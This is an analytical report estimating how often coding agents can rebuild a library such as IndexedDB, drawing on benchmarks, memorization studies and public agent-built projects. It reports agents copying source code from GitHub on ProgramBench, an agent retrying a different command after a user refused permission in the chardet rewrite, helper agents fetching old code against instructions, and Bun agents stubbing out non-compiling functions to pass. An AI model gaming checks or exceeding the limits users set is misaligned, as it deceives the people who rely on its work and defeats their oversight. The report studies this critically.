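A later experiment suggests that how the work is organized matters a great deal. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that passed 34.87% of ProgramBench's tests under the usual setup, and split the job into separate sessions. An analyst first studies the original program and writes down how it behaves. An implementer then writes code from those notes without using the original. The analyst compares the two programs and lists the differences for the implementer to fix, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds. If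 a round leaves code that won't compile, the system retries and, if necessary, goes back to the last version that compiled.

With this workflow, the same model passed 55.71% of the tests, more than Opus 4.7 did. Training the model on 1,648 similar tasks helped less, raising its pass rate from 34.87% to 42.84% without the workflow and from 55.71% to 56.25% with it. These figures don't measure how many programs the small model finished. But the workflow has the main features of Lawson's loop: fresh sessions, notes in files and a rule that stops the agent from quitting early. So a base rate from agents that worked in one short session is probably too low for a setup like Lawson's.

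### Cheating, and what the tests miss

ProgramBench cut off internet access after early trials in which Claude Opus 4.5, the model Lawson used, identified the project a program came from and copied the source code from GitHub. In a later test, four models had internet access but were told not to look up the source code. A panel of nine AI judges flagged cheating in 36% of the tasks for Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Opus 4.6 and 20% for Gemini 3 Flash. The judges disagreed on 40 to 57% of the tasks for those three models. Many disagreements were about whether reading the source code of a program's dependencies counts as cheating.

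Snorkel AI (2026), which runs its own coding benchmark, notes that the ProgramBench team has since written about agents gaming the benchmark even with internet access blocked. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a 50-task revision with extra controls against duplicate tests, unfair tests and loopholes. A program still counts as resolved only if it passes every test.

The tests compare outputs and don't measure speed, memory or disk use, so a rebuilt database could pass them all and still take a minute to find one record. Among the agents' programs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the human-written originals. Shorter code isn't necessarily worse, but it may leave out handling for cases that the tests don't reach.

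### Zero2Repo

Lawson's agent worked from a written specification, not from a finished program it could run. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark closest to his project in this respect. The agent gets an empty folder, a document describing what the software must do, and a list of the names and inputs that other programs will use to call it. It has two hours and never sees the tests or a reference version. It can't reach code-hosting sites or install the original package, and it earns credit only if every hidden test passes.

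One of the 17 tasks is a library that reads settings files. Callers must be able to supply their own method for converting decimal numbers, but whole numbers must bypass it. The hidden tests supply an exact decimal type and check that 0.1 comes back as exactly 0.1, without the usual tiny rounding error. An agent can easily meet the main part of a requirement like this and miss the exception.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with one run per task. The table shows ten of those combinations.

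| Model | Agent software | Solved, of 17 | Time for all tasks | Cost for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | 4 h 13 min | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | 9 h 35 min | $196 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | 5 h 18 min | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | 10 h 14 min | $178 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | 6 h 20 min | $59 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | 3 h 45 min | $16 |
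| Gemini 4 Argon | OpenCode | 9 | 13 h 25 min | $85 |
| Grok 4.7 | Cursor | 8 | 15 h 20 min | $79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OpenCode | 7 | 4 h 13 min | $3 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 5 | 13 h 35 min | $85 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks with one kind of agent software and 12 with another. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, because Astra tried each task only once with each kind of software. The run that solved 15 tasks failed one that the other run solved, because it failed 2 of that task's 507 tests.

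Near misses like that are common. Across all 18 combinations, agents solved 134 of 306 runs (44%). Another 121 runs produced software that failed at least one test, and 95 of those passed at least 90% of the tests. One failed run by Opus 5.5 passed 387 of 388.

Of the remaining 51 failures, 28 happened because the agent ran out of time, 19 because it stopped without submitting anything, and four because it hit a token limit or its tests were interrupted. For someone with a deadline, these are worse than a near miss, because there may be nothing usable to repair. None of the 51 involved Astra or Opus 5.5.

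No combination solved a C navigation library, which estimates a vehicle's position from sensor readings, although one passed 316 of its 320 tests. The task most like implementing IndexedDB's transaction rules is probably an HTTP library that must track which messages may come next on a connection. Nine of the 18 combinations solved it, including all four that used Astra or Opus 5.5.

Results from a year ago were much weaker. In NL2Repo-Bench, which Ding and colleagues released in December 2025, agents write Python libraries from 104 written specifications. The best agents passed fewer than 40% of the tests on average, while the best combination in Zero2Repo passed more than 99%. The NL2Repo-Bench agents also had more help, because their specifications include the original library's architecture and module layout, according to *Repo0* (2026). The tasks differ, so the gap doesn't measure the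 improvement exactly, but easier tasks alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### A base rate for a library of this size

Zero2Repo is the best starting point for an estimate because most of its tasks are libraries, the agent works from a written description, and the models are recent. Astra and Opus 5.5, each used with two kinds of agent software, solved the task in 52 of 68 runs (76%). Every run passed at least 94% of the hidden tests.

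The 76% success rate is probably too high for IndexedDB. The best combination needed an average of 15 minutes per task, while Lawson's agent worked for a few hours, so most of the tasks are probably smaller than his. The researchers also took the first 11 tasks from famous projects that the models had very likely seen in training. The same four combinations succeeded in 37 of 44 runs (84%) on those tasks and 15 of 24 (63%) on the other six. Fame may not be the only reason for the difference, because those six include the navigation library and mostly use less common languages.

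MirrorCode's programs are larger, and its 56% came from an older model working without outside libraries. Together with the 63%, this suggests a base rate of about 60% for a current agent passing every hidden test in one attempt at a library of this size, given a good written specification. If passing 90% of the tests is enough, the rate is probably around 90%.

ProgramBench would give a figure much lower than 60%. It deserves less weight because its agents had to discover most of the specification by experiment and usually stopped early. But it has far more tasks than the other two benchmarks, and its tasks were chosen less selectively, so the 60% could easily be 20 percentage points too high.

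The choice of tasks may also make agents look better at database work than they are. Benchmarks need tests that give the same result every time, so ProgramBench excludes any test that the original program doesn't pass consistently. This sensible rule tends to remove tests of behavior that depends on timing, which is the hardest part of IndexedDB. None of the Zero2Repo tasks is a database, and a program that only reads input and prints output doesn't have to keep overlapping transactions from interfering with each other.

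Other benchmark design choices make agents look worse. An agent building IndexedDB can run the public tests and see what it got wrong, which neither ProgramBench nor Zero2Repo allows. It can also use SQLite, and its owner can restart it if it stops early. The results may also omit the strongest models. Zero2Repo excluded Claude Fable 5.1 because the model had sometimes declined to proceed on safety grounds during task construction.

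## How can one tell whether an agent wrote the code or remembered it?

Most of the programs in these benchmarks are open source, and AI companies train their models on public code, so an agent that rebuilds one of them may be working partly from memory. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains the program it has to write or that program's tests. If memory explains most of the success, a base rate of 60% is a poor guide to an agent's chances with a database that nobody has built before. Copied code can also come with someone else's license, which is a legal risk for anyone who wants to ship the library.

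### Four things "not copied" can mean

| Meaning | How to check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No copied text | Run a plagiarism detector on the new code and existing implementations | The same logic in different words |
| No borrowed design | Have an expert compare how the programs work inside | Whether two similar designs arose independently |
| No access to the source during the work | Block the internet, or read a log of everything the agent opened | What the model already knew |
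| No exposure in training | Search the training data, or write a new task after training has ended | Knowledge of similar programs |

A library can pass one of these checks and fail another. An agent with no internet connection could still reproduce a file from memory, and an agent with the original open could write quite different code.

Access is the easiest of the four to control, but the rules have to be detailed. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* reprints the ProgramBench rules in its 2026 appendix. They forbid an agent to download the original program's source code, or to install the program as a package and read the copy left on the disk. They include a warning that the session record will go on an "online wall of shame." Rules like these don't work well without a technical barrier. In the trial where Yang and colleagues relied on instructions alone, looking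 up source code accounted for 79 to 95% of the flagged runs.

Exposure in training is the hardest to check. Djiré, Barr and colleagues point out in *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) that companies rarely disclose which code they trained on, so outsiders have to infer exposure from how a model behaves.

### The chardet rewrite

A dispute in March 2026 involved all four meanings. Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text file's encoding, for example whether Japanese text is in UTF-8 or Shift JIS. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a license that requires modified versions to keep the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, wanted a looser license so that Python's standard library could include it. He rewrote it with Claude in five days and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT license.

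Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code" and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*).

He was comparing the rewrite with clean-room engineering, the established way to replace a program without copying it. Compaq used this method in 1982 to replace IBM's BIOS, the software that starts a PC. One team studied the BIOS and wrote a specification, and a second team wrote new code from that specification. In a proper clean room, the second team never reads the original source, so any resemblance must come from the specification or from chance. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) explains that agents undermine this practice because the same loop that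 writes the new code can also read the old code whenever it is public.

Blanchard replied that he had not had two separate teams, but that a clean room is only "a means to an end," a way to ensure that the new code does not derive from the old. He thought he could measure this directly with JPlag, a plagiarism detector. It found a maximum similarity of 1.29% between the new code and the previous release, while earlier releases mostly resembled each other by 80% or more. He also said that Claude had started in an empty repository with no access to the old source.

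The account he later published, with transcripts of every session, shows that agents did read some of the old code. On the first day, an agent tried to search his local copy of chardet. When he refused permission, it tried another command, and it stopped only after he moved the new project to a different folder. He then asked Claude to read several old files that he had written almost entirely himself. Two days after Claude had finished the detection code, helper agents fetched a 567-line file from the old version, despite his instruction not to look at old code. His summary mentions three sessions in which agents read old source, but his detailed log lists five.

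Blanchard also concedes that Claude had learned chardet in training. When he asked it to describe the library without looking anything up, it remembered the design better than the code itself. It explained the main components and how they settle ties between encodings, but it left out several detectors, got a formula wrong and invented names for states that the real code only numbers.

So the rewrite does well on copied text, probably well on design, and fails on both access and training. It is unsettled whether that is enough legally. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis for requiring version 7 to stay under the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected material carried over from earlier versions. Willison tends to agree but finds both sides credible. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, no court has ruled on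 whether code counts as an independent creation when someone gives an AI the original as input.

### What a similarity score misses

JPlag compares the sequence of small code elements, such as keywords and brackets, and ignores variable names and layout. It found three matches between chardet 6 and chardet 7, totalling 47 elements: a list of imports, the setup of a command-line tool and a false alarm. So few matches are strong evidence against cutting and pasting.

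The average similarity score can be low even when code is reused. Blanchard carried the detection code forward unchanged into version 6.0.0, but he also added so much other material that the average similarity with the previous release was only 3.3%. The maximum stayed at 80%, so it is the better figure to use.

Blanchard's third measure was git blame, a tool that lists who submitted the last change to each line. It credited all 3,931 lines of version 7 to Blanchard and none to Pilgrim, although Claude had written the code. The tool can't trace an idea that an agent remembered and phrased differently.

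*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models memorize functions from their training data. The researchers used open models whose developers had published one snapshot from before training on a certain collection of code and one from after. They gave both snapshots the opening of a function from that collection and had them write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and both new versions on ten inputs. The researchers counted the function as memorized if the later snapshot's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs and the earlier snapshot's version didn't.

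The models reproduced 0.3 to 1.0% of the functions almost word for word, and another 0.3 to 3.4% with the same behavior but different text. In one case, the later snapshot reproduced the original's fixed values for particular cities inside a completely restructured function. For the largest model, text comparison missed 92% of the functions whose behavior the model had memorized, and two thirds of the functions it flagged were false alarms that didn't behave like the original.

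These percentages are shares of the functions the researchers tested, so they don't mean that 3% of an agent's library is copied. The researchers also gave the models the exact opening of each function, which made recall easier. An agent starting from an empty folder doesn't have that help. But the larger of two related models memorized more, and today's leading models are probably far larger than either. Memorized behavior was also most common where the training data contained many variants of the same logic, as is the case for IndexedDB, which has an open-source implementation in every major browser.

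Someone who suspects borrowed design therefore has to compare how the programs work. Chardet's old version runs dozens of detectors in parallel, each keeping its own score, while version 7 passes the text through 12 stages that narrow down the candidates. Some overlap is innocent, and Blanchard points to encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM whose developers arrived at the same basic techniques. American courts deal with this by filtering out whatever the problem dictates and comparing what remains. For IndexedDB, file names taken from the specification would be filtered out. The homemade event system that Lawson noticed in both his build and fake-indexeddb is a better reason for suspicion.

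### Does memory raise the scores?

Models have clearly remembered code on one well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which asks them to fix real bugs in public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 prompted three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. In some cases, all three could reproduce the human fix or the wording of the task. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Lawson used, reproduced a four-line change and the exact wording of the programmer's comment above it.

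Memory also helped models pass hidden tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the task description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this setting around version 4.1. An agent building IndexedDB could benefit in the same way, because its tests are public too. But a 4,000-line library is much larger than a four-line fix, and Claude's errors about chardet suggest that recall gets less reliable as the program gets bigger.

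Another approach is to alter a familiar task slightly and see whether performance drops sharply. When Djiré and colleagues corrupted a few characters in a Shakespeare poem that GPT-4o had memorized, its ability to continue the text dropped suddenly. Its performance declined gradually when they corrupted a recent BBC article, which it couldn't have seen in training.

They then applied small changes to the inputs of 19 coding benchmarks and recorded the sharpest drop for each of eight open models. StarCoder's sensitivity score reached 0.8 on one benchmark, while QwenCoder stayed below 0.4 on most. CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws that researchers had long suspected of contamination, scored under 0.1 for every model. This suggests that exposure to a benchmark doesn't always make a model rely on memory. A sharp drop can also mean that the model never understood the subject well, so the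 test alone doesn't prove memorization. The models are also small and old by current standards.

### Screens, rare languages and private programs

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's target programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that had passed the screen and failed on some that showed evidence of memorization. Epoch AI concludes from this that memory didn't dominate the results but may have contributed.

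That conclusion seems right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears. The memorized programs that agents failed to rebuild may have been harder. And a program could pass a screen for recited code even if the model has absorbed its logic, as Meeus and colleagues found. A comparison of memorized and unmemorized programs of similar difficulty would be more convincing.

A second precaution is to require a language other than the original's. The Ada versions on MirrorCode's leaderboard could serve this purpose, but Epoch AI's headline score averages them with the Go versions, which hides any gap between them. The MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Import AI, reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages for $100 to $400 each. The original is in Go, so those versions can't all be copies of its text, but they could still be translations of a design the models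 remembered.

Yang and colleagues tried the same precaution on ProgramBench, with mixed results. When they banned the original's language, scores fell for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, as one would expect if those models had relied on remembered code. But all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. The ban pushed agents toward Python, which they chose in 51% of runs instead of 36%, and some may just write better Python. The test therefore can't separate the effect of memory from the other effects of changing languages.

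Tests in stranger languages show more clearly how agents handle unfamiliar ones. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents 80 short problems in each of four languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for instance, has only a handful of one-character commands. The table compares the results with the same models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

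| Model | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 87.5% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.3% | 13.8% | 88.8% | 21.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 81.3% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 2.5% | 76.8% |

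Models that perform almost equally on familiar Python projects differ widely here. The two strongest often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, then tested the output. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4 dropped from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. So an unusual language doesn't necessarily stop an agent from relying on a familiar one. The agents did find the method without a hint, which is impressive and counts against the idea that they only repeat what they have seen. However, the problems were tasks like sorting a list, which every model could already do in Python.

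As a third precaution, Epoch keeps three of MirrorCode's 25 programs secret, two of which count toward the leaderboard. This prevents companies from training on the benchmark's tests and materials for those programs. But a model may still have seen a program's source code in training if that code was ever public. Two programs are also too few to measure how much remembering code helps agents with the others.

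### Human engineers learn from existing code too

People often reply that humans also draw on code they have seen, so disqualifying authors for earlier exposure would rule out most experts. Blanchard had spent more than a decade working on chardet. Engineers who build IndexedDB for one browser can read the other browsers' code. The free software movement began with people reimplementing Unix, many of whom had seen the original.

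As a legal argument, this is weaker than it seems. Companies set up clean rooms because they worried about what human engineers remembered, and they usually kept anyone who had read the source off the writing team. A model trained on the source resembles the engineer Compaq would have kept out. Its memory may also be more exact than that engineer's. Opus 4.5 reproduced a stranger's code comment word for word, which few people could do.

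It is much stronger as an argument about ability. Having read SQLite's source doesn't count against a database engineer, because people expect the engineer to use that knowledge on new problems. The question is whether agents can do this too. The chardet rewrite is some evidence that they can, since Claude knew the old design and wrote a program with a different one. But Blanchard supplied requirements and worked out a design document with Claude before coding began, so some of the originality may be his. The Brainfuck results are better evidence that the strongest models can do this, and they also show that weaker models can score well on familiar work without this ability.

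### What an unfamiliar database would look like

A fair test would keep IndexedDB's difficulty and change its rules. Suppose engineers wrote a private specification for the market-stall shop's database with three differences:

- Strings come before numbers in the order of keys.
- A cursor shows the data as it was when the cursor opened, so an order that the page deletes halfway through still appears.
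- A transaction stays open while the page waits for the card company's reply, but after ten seconds the database closes it and undoes its changes.

An agent could satisfy the first rule by remembering IndexedDB and swapping two values. The other two are harder to add to remembered code, because one requires the database to keep old versions of records for its cursors and the other rules out the remembered scheduler, which commits transactions automatically.

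The engineers would write the specification after the model's training had ended and keep it and the hidden tests offline, so that the model could not have memorized them. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks for the same reason, although they are expensive to produce. The agent would have no internet access, but it could use SQLite and a common programming language, so that the test measures database work rather than skill in an uncommon language.

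The same agent would also build standard IndexedDB under the same conditions. A lower score on the altered version could mean that the agent had relied on memory or that the new rules were harder, and looking at the individual failures would help to show which. If the agent fails 60 of 1,000 tests on the altered database, and in 50 of them its answer is exactly what real IndexedDB would return, it was following its memory instead of the specification. If the wrong answers don't match real IndexedDB in this way, the new rules were probably just harder.

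Even in this test, the agent would still know about sorted indexes, locks and how to undo a half-finished change, as any engineer hired for the job would. The 60% base rate for passing every hidden test comes from tasks whose original code is public, so it is probably too high for a database like this one. Around 45 or 50% seems a reasonable guess for the best current agents, but no published experiment is similar enough to check it.

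## What do the larger public builds show?

The 60% estimate comes from benchmarks, where the work ends once researchers have scored it. Published programs are a second set of comparable cases. They can show what happens after an agent's program passes its tests, because other people can read the code, attack it or give it to users. Eight large builds from 2026 have enough public detail to compare, and three of them are databases.

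### Three databases built on or after SQLite

In February, the developer kiankyars (2026) had six agents write a SQLite-like database in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory mistakes. Two agents ran on Claude, two on OpenAI's Codex and two on Google's Gemini. Each claimed a task by creating a lock file, wrote the code, compared the code's results with SQLite's and uploaded the change. They produced almost 19,000 lines in two to three days. Of the 154 changes they uploaded, 84 only claimed or released tasks.

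The database passed all 282 of its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, but the agents had written those tests themselves. Readers soon found that it mishandled NULL, which means an unknown value in SQL, the standard database query language. Joining NULL to the word "hello" should give NULL, but the database returned "NULLhello", and comparing NULL with 5 crashed it. Another reader thought 282 tests were far too few, and pointed out that a recent AI-assisted port of an HTML library had relied on about 9,200.

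kiankyars then tried SQLLogicTest, a public suite of queries with known answers. The database passed 64 queries, while one file in the suite has more than 1,000. Most of the failures involved parts of SQL that the agents hadn't implemented. It also can't handle several users at once. kiankyars calls it a "simulacrum" of SQLite's architecture and says that it isn't a production database.

Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, got much further in July. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) reports that its agents had SQLite's 835-page manual but no source code, tests, internet access or copy of SQLite to run. Planner agents divided up the work and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor graded the results with the same public suite, which the agents didn't know about. Four combinations of models passed between 73% and 85% of the tests after four hours, and all four later reached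 100%. The runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. The published comparison stops at four hours, so it doesn't show whether any of them would have met an eight-hour deadline.

Cursor also ran its previous system on the same task with the same models, and those runs passed between 11% and 77% at four hours. In one, agents uploaded 68,000 changes in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 conflicts with each other's work, so the team paused the run. With the same model, the new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Among other changes, it gives conflicts to a neutral agent and has separate agents review the code. As with ProgramGym, better organization made a large difference without a better model.

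This suite only checks whether queries return the right answers, so a score of 100% doesn't show whether the data would survive a power cut. The shortest version with a perfect score had 4,645 lines of engine code, compared with SQLite's 75,000, so the suite probably leaves much of SQLite untested. Lin writes that the team checked for cheating but only glanced at code quality. The version Cursor published comes from a separate run by Claude Opus 4.8 alone, which the team graded only informally.

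The third database, DoltLite, has been examined more closely. DoltHub sells Dolt, a database that keeps a version history of its tables, much as programmers do with code. In March, DoltHub's chief executive had agents build DoltLite by replacing SQLite's storage layer with one modeled on Dolt's. After about four hours, it passed all 87,000 of SQLite's acceptance tests, according to DoltHub's *A Week In Gas Town* (2026). By the end of the week, the agents had written about 18,000 lines of code for $3,000, and the chief executive had deliberately read none of it.

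The tests had missed a lot. On the fourth day, DoltLite crashed during a speed benchmark with larger tables. On the fifth, he told Claude to compare DoltLite's storage code with Dolt's, and Claude found that it had left out the method that makes Dolt's updates fast. Claude's first attempt to add this method worked only for small tables.

A colleague who had worked on Dolt's storage for six years then spent a couple of days reading the code, which had grown to about 23,000 lines. DoltHub's *DoltLite Code Review Highlights* (2026) describes three serious faults:

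- The code overwrote the pointer to the newest data before making sure that the data itself was on disk. After a badly timed power cut, the pointer could lead to nothing.
- If the list of all the database's branches was missing or damaged, the code ignored the error and opened the database anyway.
- When two programs had the same database open, one could silently erase what the other had saved.

The reviewer found the first two by reading, and confirmed the third by opening the database in two windows. If the market-stall shop ran DoltLite on a file shared by two programs, it could lose Ada's order after telling her it was saved. He thought Claude could fix most of the specific problems quickly, but was less sure that the overall design could become a reliable product.

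### Two browsers

In January, Cursor had tried an even bigger project, FastRender, a web browser written by a swarm (a large group of agents working on one project). The swarm peaked at about 2,000 agents, and its longest run lasted about a week. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that people could stop the agents during a run but not steer them. The agents had copies of the web's specifications and compared screenshots of their pages with correct ones.

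The first reactions were skeptical, partly because the project's automatic checks were failing and Cursor hadn't explained how to build the browser. Cursor added instructions within days. Willison (2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*) followed them and got a working browser. It displayed Google's home page legibly, though a huge plus sign appeared near the search button.

The agents had switched off JavaScript because their JavaScript engine wasn't finished. They had also used an existing library for part of the page layout, though the aim was to build a browser from scratch. Lin hadn't told them which libraries they could use. Anyone setting a similar task for a database would have to say whether SQLite is allowed, or the agent would make that choice itself.

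Annoyed by the publicity around FastRender, a developer called embedding-shapes built a rival browser in three days with a single Codex agent. It has 20,000 lines, compared with about 1.6 million for FastRender, and uses no outside Rust libraries, although the operating system draws its text and images. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that it displayed Willison's own site with everything in the right place except for one missing image. FastRender attempts more of the web, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that neither the number of agents nor the number of lines is a good measure of what a project has achieved.

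Both browsers remained demonstrations. Lin told Willison that Cursor never meant FastRender for real use and later wrote that it "fell far short of polished software."

### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In February, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language in two weeks, for just under $20,000. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they worked in loops like Lawson's, without internet access. The compiler has 100,000 lines and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It can compile SQLite, and it can compile Linux for three types of processor.

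Carlini left the coding to the agents and spent most of his effort on their tests. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug and kept overwriting each other's fixes. He solved this with a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC, the standard open-source C compiler, and a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed to run, the problem had to be in one of the selected files. Different agents could then work on different files.

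The finished compiler can't replace GCC. Its programs run slower than GCC's even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one stage of building Linux for ordinary PCs. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features kept breaking old ones. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, creator of the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

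### vinext

Next.js is a popular framework for building websites, made by the hosting company Vercel. In February a manager at Vercel's competitor Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of it in a week, spending about $1,100 on tokens. Faulkner says in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* that the result, vinext, covers 94% of Next.js's programming interface. Vinext relies on an existing tool, Vite, for much of the hard work, as Lawson's build relied on SQLite.

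Faulkner planned the architecture with Claude for a couple of hours and then gave it one task at a time. Claude wrote the code and tests, and a change was merged once the tests passed. The project had more than 2,000 tests by the end of the week, some taken directly from Next.js. Faulkner had to correct Claude regularly, because it sometimes wrote plausible code that didn't match how Next.js behaves.

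Cloudflare called vinext experimental, but at least one customer was already using it on a public site. Two founders of the security company Hacktron ran their own AI tool on it as soon as they saw the announcement. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, Pedhapati and Jaiswal list 24 problems that they confirmed by hand, four of them critical. In the worst one, two people who loaded a page at the same moment could get each other's login sessions, a case the tests didn't cover because they sent only one request at a time.

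Another problem came from a rule that wasn't in the documentation or the tests. Next.js avoids sharing a stored response between users if the request contained login details. vinext shared these responses, so it could send the first user's profile to everyone. An agent building IndexedDB could also miss an unwritten rule if the Web Platform Tests don't cover it.

Vercel's chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced that his company had found seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Hacktron sells security reviews, so neither is neutral. But Pedhapati and Jaiswal published working attacks and report that the problems they found were later fixed.

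vinext survived this. It reached its first beta about 20 weeks after the announcement of the one-week build, according to *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1*. Cloudflare now recommends it as the default way to run Next.js sites on its Workers hosting service, while still labeling it a beta.

### The Bun rewrite

Bun, which does the same job as Node.js, is the clearest example of agent-written code in wide use. Its developers had written more than 535,000 lines of it in the language Zig, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks that Rust largely prevents. In May, Bun's creator had Claude translate the whole program into Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he had early access to Claude Fable 5.

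*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes far more preparation than a single prompt. Sumner spent three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. In the full run, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others saw only the changes and had to look for errors in them, and a fourth applied the corrections.

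The project had several false starts. Agents sharing a folder ran commands that interfered with each other's work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty ones. He changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. On Linux, the finished version passed more than 60,000 tests containing about 1.4 million checks, and he says that no tests were skipped or deleted.

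Sumner still didn't consider it ready for release. Over the following weeks, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers around the clock. They found and fixed 19 regressions, or bugs that the old version didn't have. In one, the Zig code did some necessary work inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the version that users get, so the work happened only in the developers' version.

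Claude Code has shipped with the Rust version since June 17, about five weeks after the tests passed. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program. The database company Prisma also put the Rust version into production, on a hosting service where the old one could hang after a pause. Bun (2026) released the Rust version to everyone as version 1.4 on August 20. That release also uses much less memory and processor time, but Bun attributes most of this to later changes in how it manages memory, so the improvement is weak evidence of the translation's quality.

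The developer Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, calls the result "absolutely mind blowing." He thinks people undersell it when they say the agents had it easy because they could compare everything with the old program, and he points out that the code now runs reliably on millions of machines. He is right about reliability, but the objection matters for this forecast because the agents were translating source code they could read, and an agent asked for a new database would have nothing to translate.

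### The eight builds compared

| Project | What the agents could check against | Human steering | Time | Cost | Lines of code | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite-like engine | Real SQLite and their own tests | Set-up and restarts | 2–3 days | Most of a week's allowance on two subscriptions | 19,000 | Experiment |
| Cursor's SQLite | The manual | None reported during runs | More than 4 hours | $1,339–$10,565 | 4,645 and 9,908 in two runs | Research project |
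| DoltLite | SQLite's tests, Dolt's source code | Frequent, by an expert | 1 week | $3,000 | 18,000 | Prototype that could lose data in April |
| FastRender | Web specifications, screenshots | None during runs | About 3 weeks | Not given | More than 1 million | Research project |
| One-agent browser | Not given | Frequent | 3 days | Not given | 20,000 | Demonstration |
| C compiler | Test suites, GCC | Mostly through the tests | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | 100,000 | Research prototype |
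| vinext | Next.js's documentation and tests | Frequent | 1 week | $1,100 | Not given | Beta, and Cloudflare's recommended default |
| Bun | The old source code and tests | Near-constant monitoring | 11 days | $165,000 | 1 million | General release in August |

The costs aren't fully comparable. Most are for tokens alone and leave out the salaries of the people in charge.

### What the successful builds have in common

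The two projects that reached users, vinext and Bun, both had detailed documentation or source code to follow, a large test suite that existed before the agents started, and an experienced developer who corrected them. The builders give similar explanations. DoltHub credits two existing programs to learn from, a large set of tests, an expert in charge and a nearly unlimited budget. Faulkner thinks vinext would have gone much less well if the documentation, the tests, the underlying build tool or the recent model had been missing.

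These lists are plausible, but nobody tested them by removing one item to see what happened. Cursor's SQLite experiment comes closest to such a test. Its agents had no reference program, no ready-made tests and apparently no guidance during the run, yet they got every query in the hidden test suite right. Outside tests may therefore matter less than they did in February. But the agents had an unusually thorough manual for a program that the models had almost certainly seen in training, and Cursor's engineers had spent months improving the system that coordinated the agents.

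The expert seems to matter most when the tests don't catch a problem. In the first version of DoltLite, when one user switched to another branch of the data, every other user was switched too. DoltHub's chief executive knew from building Dolt that this would cause crashes and told the agent to change it. Someone without that experience might not have noticed the problem until users complained.

IndexedDB comes with both a specification and outside tests, so it belongs with the easier cases.

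### The failures that nobody publishes

People are much more likely to write about an ambitious project that worked than one they abandoned after two days. This selection bias can be very large, so the share of successes in the table is not a reliable base rate.

Suppose 100 teams ask agents to build a database and 20 succeed. If 80% of the successful teams publish their results and only 5% of the others do, readers see 16 successes and 4 failures. The success rate looks like 80% when it is really 20%.

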